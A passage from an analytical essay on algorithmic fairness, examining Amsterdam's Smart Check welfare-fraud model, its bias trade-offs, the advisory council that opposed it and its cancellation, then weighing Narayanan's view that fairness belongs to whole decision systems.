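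The city then had to choose a measure of fairness. The figures below, from Lighthouse Reports, are for the original model, which predicted whether an application needed investigating.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

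The city chose the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups and thought that predictive value focused too narrowly on efficiency. This is a reasonable standard for society, but it protects individual applicants unequally. The figures imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others needed no investigation. If the city had cut the non-Dutch figure in the last row to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

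In tests in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern, with women and Dutch nationals more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The developers responded by giving less weight in training to past non-Western applicants whose applications had contained errors and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished, but the difference in predictive value grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The impossibility theorems rule out perfect equality on every measure but not improvement on several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs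 as mathematically guaranteed. Still, the theorems make it unwise to repair one measure without checking the others.

### The council that said no

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, a welfare advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Its reasons were that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a site that publishes the city's research, the council also considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of risk and objected to the lack of democratic control.

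The developers removed age and some other variables, and carried on. Members of the elected city council learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

So the people whom Smart Check would score could improve it but not refuse it. Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. It was crucial to the list of variables, but the Participation Council's advice on whether to build the model had no visible effect for 20 months. A brief by the Munich institute IEAI (2025), based on a different participation project in Amsterdam, stresses that organisers must make their objectives clear so that people know what to expect. With Smart Check, the council thought it was advising on whether to build the model, when the city wanted comments on its design.

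In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for flagging was too low, because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

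The city's evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the test for bias was inconclusive. The journalists' account is more detailed and uses outcome figures that the city supplied, so it is probably the better guide to performance. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

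Some staff wanted another year to refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council backed his decision the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In 2024 the municipality also repealed the ordinance that had set up the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

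In effect, Amsterdam had set a minimum guarantee. The team knew from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias, and the city did cancel it, even though that was expensive. But the city applied the guarantee only to the model. Screening went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, although an ineffective model would not have corrected the caseworkers' bias either. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, thought the old process had always been discriminatory too.

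### Whether fairness belongs to algorithms

Amsterdam spent four years trying to make an algorithm fair. Narayanan doubts that an algorithm is the kind of thing that can be fair.

1. Someone who asks whether an algorithm is fair may be asking about its statistical properties, such as its error rates, or about the whole system that makes the decisions.
2. Statistical properties have only a loose connection with what happens to people, because that also depends on staff, rules and institutions.
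3. The fairness of the whole system does depend on what happens to people, but nobody can assess it by looking at the algorithm alone.
4. So calling the algorithm itself fair or unfair is a category error. It attributes to one part something that only the whole can have.

His best evidence for the second step comes from Kentucky, where introducing risk scores for defendants benefited white people more than black people. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties eased bail terms more in response to the scores than judges in more racially mixed cities did, which an audit of the scores would have missed. Within any one county, black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

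Narayanan would therefore ask how to design "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software decide together, instead of how to make algorithms fair. This allows more options than the policies Gupta and colleagues compare, which all turn a score into a decision. For example, an organisation could collect less data and spend the money on helping more people, which under some conditions does more good even if it identifies the neediest less accurately. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how else Amsterdam could have spent the money, and gave the example of hiring more people to make personal contact with those it was trying to reach. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city to end the project, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied.

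The argument convincingly shows where to look for injustice, but the term "category error" overstates it. It makes sense to call a shop's scales biased if they read heavy, and to expect customers to be overcharged unless the shopkeeper corrects for the error, even though scales can't cheat anyone. COMPAS similarly overstated women's risk compared with men's. Narayanan's view is compatible with this, since he accepts fairness metrics as diagnostics.

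The division between subjects, implementers and society mostly survives his argument because it concerns the conduct of organisations rather than algorithms. A refused applicant complains about what the lender did to her, and equal treatment, sound grounds and respect are all duties of the organisation. The idea that each group has its own metric does not survive, and the COMPAS figures had already made it doubtful.

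His argument does weaken the distinction between the implementer and society. A bank and the public can be on opposite sides of a negotiation, but in Amsterdam the city ran the model, and its elected council was supposed to represent the public, control the city and approve the result. An implementer is also less unified than the term suggests. Groot Wassink, the data scientists and the caseworkers wanted different things from Smart Check, and each could have made it more or less fair.

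Narayanan holds that democratic politics in the broad sense, including public debate, should settle how much disparity is acceptable. That seems right for how much a retailer should do about segregated neighbourhoods, or how a city should distribute the burden of its mistakes. It is more dangerous for the claims of individual subjects. Welfare applicants are a small and often unpopular group, and most voters will never be investigated as they are. If a majority were happy to let the city investigate people based on a random score, those people would still have a complaint against both the majority and the city.
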